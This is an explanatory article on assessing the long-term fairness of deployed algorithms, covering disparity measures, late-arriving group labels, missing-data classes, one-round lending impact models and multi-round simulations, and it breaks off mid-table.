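# Assessing the long-term fairness of deployed algorithms and revising disparity findings when missing data arrive

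## What a fairness assessment measures and what it treats as fixed

A fairness assessment of an algorithm compares how often people in different groups receive a particular decision, error or outcome. Banks assess the models that approve loans, and researchers have assessed systems used in hiring, health care and policing. Most assessments use one dataset as it stood on one date. Some researchers object that the people in the dataset change, partly because of the algorithm's own decisions. A newer objection, from 2025, is that entries missing on the day of the calculation may arrive months or years later and change the result.

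### Measuring a disparity

Suppose a bank uses a credit model to decide on 1,500 loan applications from two groups. The figures below are invented, and they include which applicants would repay if they got the loan, information no real bank has.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Would repay | 800 | 300 |
| Would repay, and received a loan | 600 | 225 |
| Would default | 200 | 200 |
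| Would default, and received a loan | 50 | 50 |
| Selection rate | 65% | 55% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision: 650 of 1,000 (65%) in group A and 275 of 500 (55%) in group B. A disparity is the difference in a rate between two groups, so the disparity in selection rates is 10 percentage points. The true positive rate is the share of people who would succeed that the bank selects. It is 600 of 800 (75%) in group A and 225 of 300 (75%) in group B, so the disparity is zero.

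Each rate has a corresponding fairness requirement. Here D = 1 means the bank grants a loan, Y = 1 means the person would repay, and G is the person's group. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal true positive rates, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). The bank in the table satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity.

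Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity, which the table can illustrate. First, a bank that predicted repayment perfectly would lend to 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and so would miss parity by 20 percentage points. Second, the bank in the table could reach parity by lending to 50 more people in group B, all of whom go on to default. This would still satisfy equal opportunity, because group B's true positive rate stays at 75%. It would violate equalized odds, a stricter requirement from the same work, which also compares the shares of would-be defaulters who get loans. Those shares would now be 25% in group A and 50% in group B. The textbook chapter *Classification* adds that careless selection of this kind gives the group a poor track record, which later looks like evidence against its members. It also records the standard complaint that equal opportunity and related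 criteria achieve little if the outcome used to measure merit reflects existing injustice.

Lenders often divide the rates instead of subtracting them, which gives the "adverse impact ratio". *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators in US finance, who named this ratio among the usual tests. For the rates in the table, the ratio is 55/65, or about 0.85, which is above the 80% threshold often cited in discussions of US discrimination law.

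In the broad sense, a disparity assessment is any calculation of disparities for a stated population and period. It need not involve an algorithm; it could be a comparison of diagnosis rates between Black and white patients in one quarter of 2018.

### Three inputs that a snapshot holds fixed

A snapshot assessment measures disparity once, on data as they stood on one date. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes most work on algorithmic fairness as assuming a constant environment and checking fairness at a single moment. Anyone who relies on the result after that date treats three inputs as fixed.

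A fairness assessment also treats the population as fixed. Statistics represents a population as a probability distribution, which *Classification* compares to a static table whose rows an analyst can draw repeatedly without changing it. But a loan can change a borrower's credit score. In the simplified lending model that Srinivasan (2020) describes in *ML-fairness-gym*, a post for Google Research, a person who repays gains credit score and a person who defaults loses some. If that rule is applied to the table and refused applicants keep their old scores, 60% of applicants in group A go up and 5% go down, while in group B 45% go up and 10% go down. If the steps up and down are the same size, group B's average score falls further behind group A's, even though the policy satisfied equal opportunity exactly.

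This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the people or data that its later decisions depend on. The loop can run through the data alone. Gohar and colleagues cite predictive policing, where extra patrols in an area lead to more reported incidents, which are then used to justify more patrols. This can happen even if the underlying amount of crime stays the same.

Recorded outcomes can also change. A borrower who is paying on time in June may default in December, so the same set of loans can show more defaults in January than in July. Some institutions still use old outcomes as a benchmark. One participant told Black and colleagues that their institution compares a new model's predictions with the historic default rates of groups such as Black and white borrowers, and treats the model as low-risk if it does not make those disparities worse.

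A fairness assessment also uses group labels, which are the recorded race, ethnicity, sex or other group membership of each person. Suppose 100 of the 500 applicants in group B left the question about race blank, and 75 of those 100 received loans. An analyst who drops the blanks finds 200 loans among 400 labelled applicants, a selection rate of 50%, and reports a disparity of 15 points. A year later the bank completes the forms, and the disparity for the same applications falls to 10 points. If the group had received the same 275 loans in total but only 35 had gone to applicants who left the question blank, the disparity would have risen from 5 points to 10 when the forms were completed.

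### The long-term argument

Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues made the best-known case for looking past the snapshot in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). Laid out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. The decisions of a deployed system change the people it decides about, or the data behind its later decisions.
2. A fairness measure computed on a fixed dataset leaves those changes out.
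3. So a system can satisfy the measure at each test while the groups drift apart.
4. Supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers and researchers score it on examples they held back, works with fixed datasets. Its ordinary methods therefore cannot reveal the drift.
5. Researchers who want to know the long-term effects of deployed systems need other methods, and simulation is a promising one.

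Whether the problem is real depends on steps 1 to 3, and mainly on how strong the feedback is. Step 4 explains only why the field neglected the problem. Srinivasan accepts that ordinary error comparisons may be adequate for systems in simple environments and directs the objection at systems with significant feedback loops or active data collection, which seems the right scope.

Within that scope, the models support the argument. According to *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), which presents a newer lending simulator, Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that a fairness criterion can harm the group it should protect after a single step of feedback, and the 2020 simulations showed that single-step analysis fails to predict behaviour over many rounds. Because these results come from models, they establish that such harm can happen but not how often it does.

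*Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* goes further, arguing that once the dynamics of deployment matter, the standard methods offer no practical guidance, and applying them naively can as easily cause injustice as repair it. This argument is more convincing about remedies than about diagnosis. If a bank lends to 75% of the creditworthy people in one group and 40% in another, its current decisions are unequal whatever happens later. But these rates don't show what would happen if the bank closed the gap by one method instead of another.

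### The late-data argument

Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, cite the 2020 work and agree with its concern for long-term impact. Then they shift it. Earlier studies of fairness over time, they point out, deal mostly with changing populations or changing systems, whereas they examine a population that stays the same while its records fill in. Their argument has this form:

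1. A disparity assessment can count a person only if it has that person's group label.
2. Some labels become available only after the assessment.
3. People with late labels differ from people with prompt ones, in their group membership and in the outcomes under study.
4. So an early assessment that leaves out unlabelled people can be wrong, and its result can change as labels arrive although the outcomes do not.
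5. Researchers should stop treating data inputs as fixed, and should re-evaluate historical disparity assessments as initially missing data become available.

The argument depends most on premise 3. If late labels belonged to a representative cross-section of each group, waiting for them would do little more than make the estimate more precise. The premise is empirical, and it held in the US primary-care records that Gosciak and colleagues studied, where patients with late labels were older and less healthy. The step from 4 to 5 also assumes that somebody still relies on the old figure. A disparity is worth recomputing if it justified a policy still in force, but may not be if nobody has consulted it since publication. Gosciak and colleagues also worry that a provider facing an audit might exploit reporting delays, deliberately or not, to get a more favourable result.

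Objections to treating data as fixed predate 2025. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) objected to discussing data as a static artifact separate from the process that produced it. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues noted that researchers mostly took training data as given, while product teams saw data collection as the main place to intervene. The 2025 work added that assessments of the same people over the same quarter can give different results depending on when they are made.

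The long-term argument and the late-data argument could each be true without the other. In the example of the blank forms, the disparity fell from 15 points to 10 although nobody's loan, income or credit score had changed. Conversely, a bank with a complete label for every applicant on the first day would still lend to some people who default and later reapply with lower credit scores. The remedies also differ and can conflict. Waiting a year for more data improves the estimate for last year's decisions, but the system keeps making new decisions during that year.

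The two processes can also combine. Labels often arrive because a person comes back and someone asks again, and an applicant the bank rejected has less reason to come back. The bank's decisions would then influence whose records become complete.

### Missing data: when it arrives and why it is missing

For someone planning a repeat assessment, the practical question about a missing entry is whether waiting will help.

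Some missing data never arrive. Many US lenders hesitate to ask applicants for their race, and Black and colleagues found that they commonly estimate it from surname and place of residence. This is a form of imputation, which means using other information to fill in a missing value or a probability for it. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) writes that most institutions running audits lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or the records are inconsistent. Even the study by Gosciak and colleagues leaves out about 11% of patients, whose race was never available, so its final figures are complete only for the rest.

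Other data arrive late. The reporting delay is the time between the first date an item could have been recorded and the date it became available. Assessors can obtain these entries by waiting, but how long they should wait is an open question.

Selective labels are a different problem, in which outcomes exist only for people who received a certain decision. The bank in the table learns whether the 650 people in group A and 275 in group B who received loans repay them. It refused another 200 people in group A and 75 in group B who would have repaid, and it will never find out who they were, however long it waits. Every known repayer in the bank's records received a loan, so true positive rates calculated from those records would be 100% for both groups under any lending policy.

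Statisticians also sort missing data into three classes by the reason for the gap. Data are *missing completely at random* when the gaps are not systematically related to anything about the people. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* gives the example of a laboratory result lost because someone dropped the test tube.

Data are *missing at random* when other recorded information fully explains any difference between people with and without the entry. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) illustrates this with simulated blood pressures. Readings are missing for 80% of young people without cardiovascular disease but only 10% of older people with it, so the average of the recorded readings is too high. Within each subgroup of age and disease status, however, missing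 and recorded readings have the same distribution, so an analyst can correct the average by working within subgroups.

Data are *missing not at random* when missing values tend to differ from recorded ones even among people who are alike in everything on record. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's example, doctors are more likely to weigh patients who look overweight, so the missing body mass index values tend to be lower than the recorded ones, and nothing else on record explains the difference.

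The same classes apply to missing group labels. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) applies them to job applicants who volunteer sensitive data for fairness monitoring, and considers the first class, missing completely at random, nearly impossible in that setting. Let G be an applicant's group and X the other recorded facts, such as education. Labels are missing at random when P(missing | G, X) = P(missing | X), and missing not at random when willingness to answer still depends on the group after accounting for X.

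An analyst who drops unlabelled people needs a narrower condition than any of these. Within each group, people with labels must have the same selection rate as people without them. If group B's applicants leave the form blank more often than group A's, but do so equally whether or not they get loans, the labels are missing not at random and the estimated disparity is still correct. If people who get loans complete more of the paperwork, the estimate can be wrong even when the labels are missing at random.

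Researchers cannot tell from the data in hand which class of missing data applies because, as Bhaskaran and Smeeth stress, the assumption concerns values nobody has seen. Late data partly help. Gosciak and colleagues observe that once a delayed label arrives, researchers can check what was missing and for whom. But they can check only the labels that arrive, and people who never provide one may differ from those who provide one late.

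### The case for the snapshot

When decisions, outcomes and labels are in one file, a snapshot assessment only requires counting, which free toolkits such as AIF360 and Fairlearn can do. Two analysts who use the same file and definitions will get the same number, but their forecasts of long-term effects can differ because each forecast depends on assumptions about how people respond to getting or being refused a loan.

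Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group. For two groups and yes-or-no decisions and outcomes, these statistics are eight proportions, which a moderate sample can estimate well. Outsiders often have no alternative to such tests, and Hardt and colleagues defend them partly because the workings of a scoring system and its training data are frequently secret. They also proved that situations with quite different causes, which people might judge quite differently, can produce identical proportions, so no oblivious test can distinguish them.

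A snapshot takes few resources, so it is also easy to repeat. US mortgage lending provides an example. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), an interagency body of US financial regulators, publishes each year's loan-level records in three vintages, which are versions of a dataset as it was available on given dates. FFIEC's *Static Datasets* lists a first file from about a month after the filing deadline, a second from at least 12 months after it and a third from at least 34 months after it. The second and third files include late and corrected submissions. For loans reported for 2022, the cut-off dates were May 1, 2023, May 1, 2024 and December 31, 2025. FFIEC (2026) released the third of these files together with the first file for 2025, which covers 4,782 institutions. An auditor who calculated a disparity for 2022 from the first file can now repeat the calculation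 on the third. The third file is final, so the published data will not include corrections that lenders make after its cut-off date.

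## Predicting how one round of decisions changes a group

A snapshot assessment gives the rates at which a bank lends to two groups. To predict how those loans will affect the groups, an analyst also needs a model of how a loan changes the borrower. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) built an early model of this kind for a single round of decisions. They asked whether demographic parity and equal opportunity leave a disadvantaged group better off than it would be with a bank that only maximises profit. They found that either criterion can raise the group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Later researchers modelled other responses to decisions and added guarantees about error, but in 2026 they were still testing methods on the same lending example.

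### The model

Liu and colleagues describe each group by its credit scores, and the bank by its lending policy. For people in a group with score x, the model uses five quantities:

- π(x) is the share of the group that has score x.
- τ(x) is the selection policy, meaning the probability that the bank lends to a member of the group with score x.
- ρ(x) is the probability that such a person would repay.
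- u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x)) is the bank's expected utility from the loan. Here u₊ is its profit if the borrower repays, and u₋, a negative number, is its loss if the borrower defaults.
- Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)) is the expected change in the borrower's score. Here c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, also negative, is the penalty for defaulting.

The bank picks the policies that maximise its total expected utility over both groups, either freely or subject to one of the two fairness criteria. The change in a group's mean score is then

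Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x),

summed over all scores. People whom the bank refuses add nothing to the sum, because Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average.

In their simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. If the probability of repayment is ρ, the expected change is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ), which is positive only when ρ is above 2/3. A borrower with a probability of 0.5 loses 37.5 points on average. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a probability of 0.8. Borrowers with probabilities between 2/3 and 0.8 would therefore gain points, on average, from loans that lose the bank money.

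### The outcome curve

The table below applies these values to an invented group of 100 people. The bank earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses four on each default.

| Probability of repayment | People | Bank's expected gain per loan | Borrower's expected score change | Group's mean change if the bank lends to this row and every row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +0.5 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
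| 70% | 20 | −0.5 | +7.5 | +12 |
| 50% | 30 | −1.5 | −37.5 | +0.75 |
| 30% | 30 | −2.5 | −82.5 | −24 |

Liu and colleagues call the plot of the last column against the selection rate (20%, 40%, 70%, 100%) the outcome curve. It rises and then falls because a bank that takes the highest scores first reaches borrowers with less and less to gain. They proved that the curve always has this shape if Δ(x) rises with the score. They also proved that, for any selection rate, taking the highest scores first is best for both the bank and the group.

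They use the curve to define several outcomes:

- A policy causes *active harm* if the group's mean score falls (Δμ < 0). In the example this happens at selection rates above about 71%.
- It causes *improvement* if the mean score rises (Δμ > 0).
- It causes *relative harm* if the group does worse than it would under the profit-maximising policy, and *relative improvement* if it does better.

The profit-maximising bank in the example lends only to the top row, and the group's mean score rises by 10.5 points. Any selection rate between 20% and 44% raises the mean by more, and 40% raises it the most. A rate of 60% causes relative harm because it raises the mean by only 4.5 points. An assessor who checked only whether scores had risen would miss that harm.

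### What happened with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues ran the model on the credit records of 301,536 people, which the Federal Reserve had assembled for a report to the US Congress. The records were drawn in June 2003 and updated in December 2004. The researchers compared Black people with white non-Hispanic people and set the groups' population shares at 18% and 82%. They counted someone as a defaulter if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. The scores and repayment rates therefore came from real data, but the loans and their effects of +75 and −150 points were simulated.

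Demographic parity caused active harm to the Black group when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when a default cost ten times that profit. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation caused no active harm at either ratio.

The ratio matters because it decides how far down the score range a bank is willing to go. Under demographic parity the bank must lend to both groups at one rate, so it raises that rate until its expected loss on the last borrower from one group cancels its expected gain on the last borrower from the other, weighted by group size. With the simulation's shares and a ratio of 4, that gives

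0.18 × p(Black) + 0.82 × p(white) = 0.8,

where each p is the repayment probability of the last person accepted from that group. Suppose the last white borrower has a probability of 87%. The last Black borrower then has a probability of only about 50%, and loses 37.5 points on average. Active harm begins when losses of this kind outweigh the gains of the group's stronger borrowers. At a ratio of 10 the right-hand side becomes 0.91, and the bank would go down to 50% in the Black group only if the last white borrower were almost certain to repay.

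The same equation explains why small groups are more exposed. If the two groups were equal in size, a probability of 87% in one would correspond to 73% in the other, which is still above 2/3. Liu and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose lending to the disadvantaged group at the rate the bank would freely choose for the other group would lower the disadvantaged group's mean score. Then demographic parity causes active harm whenever the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population.

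### When fairness criteria help

Liu and colleagues also proved in 2018 that both fairness criteria can cause relative improvement, given suitable group sizes and a disadvantaged group to which the unconstrained bank lends too little. For example, a bank that loses 10 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a repayment probability of 91%. It therefore turns away applicants with probabilities between 67% and 91%, who would gain on average from a loan. A rule that makes the bank lend more can help these applicants.

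The case for a fairness criterion is much stronger when the bank underestimates a group. Suppose the bank in the invented example misjudges half of the people in the top row and refuses them. It now lends to 10% of the group, whose mean rises by only 5.25 points. The range of selection rates that would raise the mean more than the bank's own choice grows from 20–44% to 10–58%. Liu and colleagues showed that a bank that systematically underestimates a group's scores also lends less to that group under demographic parity, and does so under equal opportunity if the errors also lower the estimated true positive rate. The criteria are therefore less likely to make the bank lend too much, and the unconstrained policy is easier to improve on. This matters in practice because people often impose a fairness criterion when they suspect that the scores undervalue a group.

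Neither criterion is always safer. If the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is lower, and repayment rises linearly with the score, equal opportunity can avoid active harm where demographic parity causes it. But equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without a fairness constraint. This can happen in a very unequal group, where most of those who would repay have high scores and already get loans. The group's true positive rate is then higher than the other group's, and the bank may equalise the two rates partly by lowering the disadvantaged group's. Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group whose selection rate starts out lower.

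### The assumption that the bank is stricter than the borrower

Much of this depends on the assumption that any loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score (formally, u(x) > 0 implies Δ(x) > 0). The reasoning is that a lender can lose the whole sum but earn only the interest, so it has more reason for caution than the applicant. Under this assumption, a profit-maximising bank can never cause active harm. That guarantee does not extend to a lender that loses only as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, perhaps because it can seize collateral. Such a lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is 50%. With the values above, every borrower it accepts whose chance of repayment is between 50% and 67% loses points on average.

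Whether the assumption holds depends on c₊ and c₋, and outside figures suggest that +75 and −150 are rough guesses. In simulated examples from myFICO, a consumer credit-score site, a payment 90 days late lowers one person's score from 607 to between 560 and 580, and another's from 793 to between 660 and 680. Milliman's *How mortgage payments impact your credit score* (2024), an analysis of a million mortgages, found that borrowers who had never missed a payment had gained an average of 7.68 points since taking out the loan. With these figures, the person at 607 would gain on average only if their repayment probability were above about 83%, and the person at 793 only if it were above about 94%. A bank that breaks even at 80% would then be *less* strict than the borrower's interest requires.

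That calculation is crude because it mixes sources, treats one late payment as a default, and attributes the whole rise in scores to the mortgage. If the gain is instead about 20 points, as Milliman reports for longer payment histories, the two thresholds fall to 65% and 86%. Still, the calculation shows that plausible values can put the borrower's threshold above or below the bank's.

The treatment of refused applicants matters as much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application may lower a score slightly, and they give a version of the formula in which refusal has its own effect. Later studies have used different rules, with different implications for a borrower who has a 50% chance of repaying:

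- In the 2018 simulation the borrower loses 37.5 points with a loan and nothing without one.
- Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, mostly keep the +75 and −150 but subtract 50 points for a refusal. The borrower is then 12.5 points better off with the loan, and the probability above which a loan beats a refusal falls from 67% to 44%.
- *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a rule under which scores rise if the repayment probability is above 50% and fall if it is below, so this borrower's score does not change.

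Valdrighi and colleagues also ask whether lending more to the disadvantaged group could benefit the bank later, a question the 2018 work left open. Borrowers just below the break-even point cost the bank little at first. Those who repay return as better prospects, and the bank can refuse those who default because they return with lower scores. In simulations on the 2003 credit data, the researchers varied the weight the lender put on reducing the worse-off group's rejection rate, from 0 to 1. When repayment added 37.5, 75 or 150 points to a borrower's score, any weight below about 0.09, 0.19 or 0.27 respectively could be improved on: some fairer policy was at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group in the next round, and better for at least one of them. At these three weights, the cut-off score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550, while the cut-off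 for white applicants stayed the same.

The comparison includes only losses from the round after deployment, so it omits any losses on the extra loans made in the first round. The result also depends on raising one group's selection rate without lowering the other's. When the researchers instead made the lender close the gap between the groups' rejection rates, the lender also refused more white applicants, and its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

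In a further experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues set the gain from repayment to zero, so that loans could only lower borrowers' scores, and judged the lender by its accuracy. Putting some weight on fairness improved the lender's later accuracy, because borrowers defaulted, their scores dropped and the lender then correctly refused more of them. Better predictions after deployment are therefore not evidence that the people affected are better off.

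### When selection helps people and when it discourages them

Decisions can change whether a person is qualified, as well as their credit score. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) models qualification as a yes-or-no state that the institution cannot see and must infer from features such as test scores. Each group has four transition probabilities, written T with two subscripts. They give the chance that a person will be qualified next time, depending on whether the person is qualified now and whether the institution accepts or rejects them.

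Acceptance may bring people resources or encouragement that make them more likely to be qualified later, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. It may also weaken their incentive to become or stay qualified, which they call the "lack of motivation" effect. Suppose a fairness constraint leads a college to admit ten more unqualified applicants from a disadvantaged group. If 30% of such applicants become qualified after admission and 20% after rejection, the group can expect one more qualified member than if all ten had been rejected. If the percentages are reversed, it can expect one fewer.

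Zhang and colleagues followed this process until the groups' qualification rates settled. They first considered two groups that respond differently to decisions but have the same distribution of features among equally qualified members. When the leg-up effect dominates in both groups, demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the long-run gap in qualification or leave it unchanged. When the lack-of-motivation effect dominates, these constraints widen the gap or leave it unchanged. The disadvantaged group does not overtake the other in either case.

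They also considered groups that respond identically but have different features, as when a test is biased against one group. Here they assumed a leg-up effect, lower scores among the disadvantaged group's unqualified members, and a large enough benefit from accepting qualified people relative to the loss from accepting unqualified ones. Equal opportunity then narrows the gap in qualification rates, while demographic parity either narrows it or puts the other group behind. If groups with different feature distributions would have reached equal qualification rates without a constraint, imposing either one makes their rates unequal.

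Zhang and colleagues used the same credit data as Liu and colleagues and assumed a leg-up effect. They found that demographic parity generally brought the two groups' repayment rates closer together than equal opportunity did. This seems to reverse the 2018 finding, although the 2018 study measured one group's average rather than the gap between groups. The two studies also made different assumptions about what happens when a person who cannot repay receives a loan. Under the leg-up assumption, that person is at least as likely to become creditworthy after receiving the loan as after being refused. In the 2018 simulation, that person defaults and loses 150 points. Someone choosing between the criteria would first have to determine which assumption is right, and neither study has data on this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the transition probabilities can be extremely hard to measure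 and that small changes in them can reverse a conclusion.

One of their results depends less on these details. If there is only one qualification rate at which a group can settle, raising any of the group's four probabilities raises that rate. Support after a decision, such as training borrowers or helping rejected applicants reapply, would work by raising these probabilities.

### Choosing a policy by its effects

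An institution that can predict how its decisions change people doesn't need a fairness criterion as a stand-in for those effects. Liu and colleagues propose that the bank maximise Δμ for the disadvantaged group, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. The best policy is again a cut-off score. The bank lends up to the peak of the outcome curve, or as far towards it as that limit allows. In the invented example, lending only to the top row earns 10 units. If the bank gives up 5 of them, it can also lend to ten people in the second row, which brings the selection rate to 30% and the group's mean gain to 11.25 points.

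This avoids lending to people who will probably be worse off for it, but the objective leaves out the other group, so a bank could meet it while the gap between the groups grew. It also uses only the mean, which can rise while many individual borrowers default. And it depends even more on an accurate Δ(x), since an error there now affects who gets a loan.

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, removed the need for a formula for Δ(x). Their algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), learns from records of decisions based on an earlier model, together with a later measurement of how each person fared, such as their savings rate two years after applying for a loan. The user states a requirement, for example that a group's average savings rate must not fall below its level under the earlier model, and a tolerated probability of error, for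 example 10%. ELF then proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the records in two and trains a candidate model on one part.
2. It reweights the later results in the other part to estimate what would have happened under the candidate. If the earlier model approved people like a certain applicant 25% of the time, and the candidate would approve them 50% of the time, the result of an approved applicant of this kind counts double.
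3. It calculates how far the candidate might fall short of the requirement, allowing for chance. If the candidate passes, ELF returns it. If not, ELF returns "No Solution Found".

Weber and colleagues proved that ELF returns a model that violates the requirement with a probability no higher than the tolerated level. The proof assumes that a given decision affects a given kind of person in the same way whichever model makes it. It also assumes that the earlier model had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. A bank that refused everyone with a score below 620 violates this assumption, because it has no loans below 620 to reweight. Finally, the proof assumes that conditions have not changed since the data were collected, which Weber and colleagues concede is awkward for a method that must wait years for its data.

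One test of ELF used records of young people in US foster care to predict whether they would have a full-time job after leaving. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that violated the separate requirements for Black and white youth. The algorithms that enforced ordinary fairness criteria violated the requirement for Black youth every time. ELF never returned a model when it had fewer than 1,000 records, but it returned one 91% of the time with 4,096. With 1,000 records, its accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the other methods.

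However, the long-term effects in this test were artificial. In the main experiment, each person's later result was 90% the model's own prediction and 10% random noise, so predicting that someone would find a job improved their result whether or not the prediction was right. There was no reason to expect algorithms built for accuracy to do well on this measure. The experiment confirms that the guarantee works when its assumptions hold, but it does not show how such predictions affect young people leaving care.

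### What an evaluator must know

To use a one-round model on a real system, an evaluator needs:

- the distribution of scores in each group, among everyone who applies;
- the probability of success at each score, including scores below the current cut-off, where selective labels mean that the institution has few or no outcomes;
- the institution's gains and losses, which determine how far a constraint will move each group's selection rate;
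- the effect of being selected, compared with being refused, at each score;
- how the institution will act on the predictions.

The effect of selection is usually the hardest to estimate, because people who get loans differ from people who don't. Randomly assigning loans solves this problem where it is feasible. *Expanding Credit Access* reports a field experiment in which researchers randomly assigned loans at 200% annual interest to marginal applicants. The study measured a wide range of outcomes, well beyond credit scores, and found that borrowers benefited on balance. An evaluator who tracks only the score may count a loan as harmful when it paid for something the borrower needed. The result concerns one kind of loan, but a fairness constraint is most likely to change decisions about marginal applicants like these.

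Without an experiment, an evaluator must rely on data from before deployment and on assumptions about cause and effect. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (2024) sets out formal conditions under which such data are enough to identify a new policy's effect on a gap between groups. Its case study uses Swiss records of about 100,000 registered unemployed people. Among them, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 points. The gap between non-citizens and citizens was about four times as large, at 15.8 points, so the choice of groups to compare also affects what a forecast can reveal.

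How predictions are used can matter more than the predictions themselves. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) uses an invented population in which 56% of women and 44% of everyone else become long-term unemployed, a gap of 12 points. The gap shrinks to 4 points under a policy modelled on one in Flanders, but grows to 17 under one modelled on an Austrian policy. Overall long-term unemployment barely changes in either case.

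Institutions may also respond to a constraint in ways that a fixed u(x) does not capture. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes work by Fu and colleagues (2022) in which a fairness requirement makes everyone worse off, including the group it is meant to protect, because firms invest less in accurate models.

Lastly, the evaluator has to choose how far ahead to forecast. Liu and colleagues studied only one round because designers usually know roughly when they will review a system, and because over longer periods changes in the wider economy might outweigh the effects of selection. A one-round forecast is therefore most useful when the review date is close and few people will have applied twice by then.

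## Simulating repeated decisions over many rounds

A one-round forecast ends before the bank retrains its model and before most borrowers apply again. Over many rounds, past decisions affect both who applies and what records the bank learns from, and the long-run result is hard to work out with formulas. Researchers therefore simulate the process. They have found problems in lending and policing that don't appear in a single round. Some simulations have also produced conflicting results, often because researchers made different assumptions about how people respond to decisions.

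### The parts of a simulation

Alongside *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour and colleagues released ML-fairness-gym, free software for building such simulations. A lending simulation has four parts:

- A population, in which each person has a group, a credit score and a probability of repaying.
- A decision rule that learns from what it observes. In the lending demonstration that accompanies *Fairness is not Static* (2020), the bank lends to everyone for the first 200 steps, then uses those loans to find the most accurate cut-off score.
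- A transition rule, which sets how a decision changes a person's credit score.
- A measure that the researchers track over time, such as the disparity in true positive rates or the difference between the groups' average scores.

At each step, an applicant arrives, and the bank sees the applicant's score and group and decides whether to lend. If it lends, the simulation randomly determines whether the applicant repays, then changes the applicant's score. The applicant may return later. Because chance affects every run, researchers usually repeat the simulation many times.

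Researchers can see everything in the simulation, while the simulated bank sees only what a real bank would. According to ML-fairness-gym's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, researchers can therefore find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid and calculate a true positive rate, which no real lender could do. They can also check whether an outside auditor with only the bank's records would reach the right conclusion.

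### Lending, college admissions and attention

D'Amour and colleagues used the software to extend three models from earlier research. In the lending model, they compared a bank that maximises profit with one that does so subject to equal opportunity. The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group. As Srinivasan reports, that group's credit scores fell further as a result, and the gap between the groups became wider than under the profit-maximising bank. But the group also received significantly more loans. An evaluator's conclusion about whether equal opportunity did harm could therefore depend on whether they track credit scores or count loans.

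In the college model, applicants can pay to raise their test scores without becoming better qualified, for example through coaching. SwissCognitive's *Google's new ML fairness gym has a clear mission* (2020) describes three colleges that the researchers compared. Two set their cut-off score once, one ignoring manipulation and the other allowing for it. The third starts with unmanipulated scores and keeps retraining on manipulated ones, which the researchers considered a reasonable model of deployed machine learning.

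To see why retraining matters, suppose applicants with a true score of 70 or more are qualified, and each group has one applicant at every whole-number score. Members of group A can add as many as 10 points, and members of group B as many as 5.

- With a fixed cut-off of 70, the college admits 15 unqualified applicants: ten from group A and five from group B. A test on honest scores would have found no errors at all.
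- A college that retrains each year sees that most applicants sitting exactly on the cut-off are unqualified, so it raises the cut-off by a point, and applicants adjust. This continues until the cut-off reaches 74. By then the college admits six unqualified people from group A and one from group B, and qualified people with true scores of 70 to 73 have to pay for coaching to get in.
- A college that anticipates manipulation makes five errors at any cut-off from 75 to 80, which is the fewest possible. At 75, all five are unqualified members of group A whom it admits. At 80, all five are qualified members of group B whom it rejects. Accuracy alone gives the college no reason to prefer one cut-off to the other.

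In the attention model, an agency, such as a police force, must divide limited attention among several sites to discover harmful incidents. This model builds partly on a model of predictive policing in which the agency learns mainly about the places it already watches.

### Equal rates every year, unequal rates overall

In the lending simulation, the equal-opportunity bank equalised true positive rates at every step, but the rates calculated over the whole simulation were unequal. The figures below are invented.

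| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants, year one | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, received a loan | 80 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
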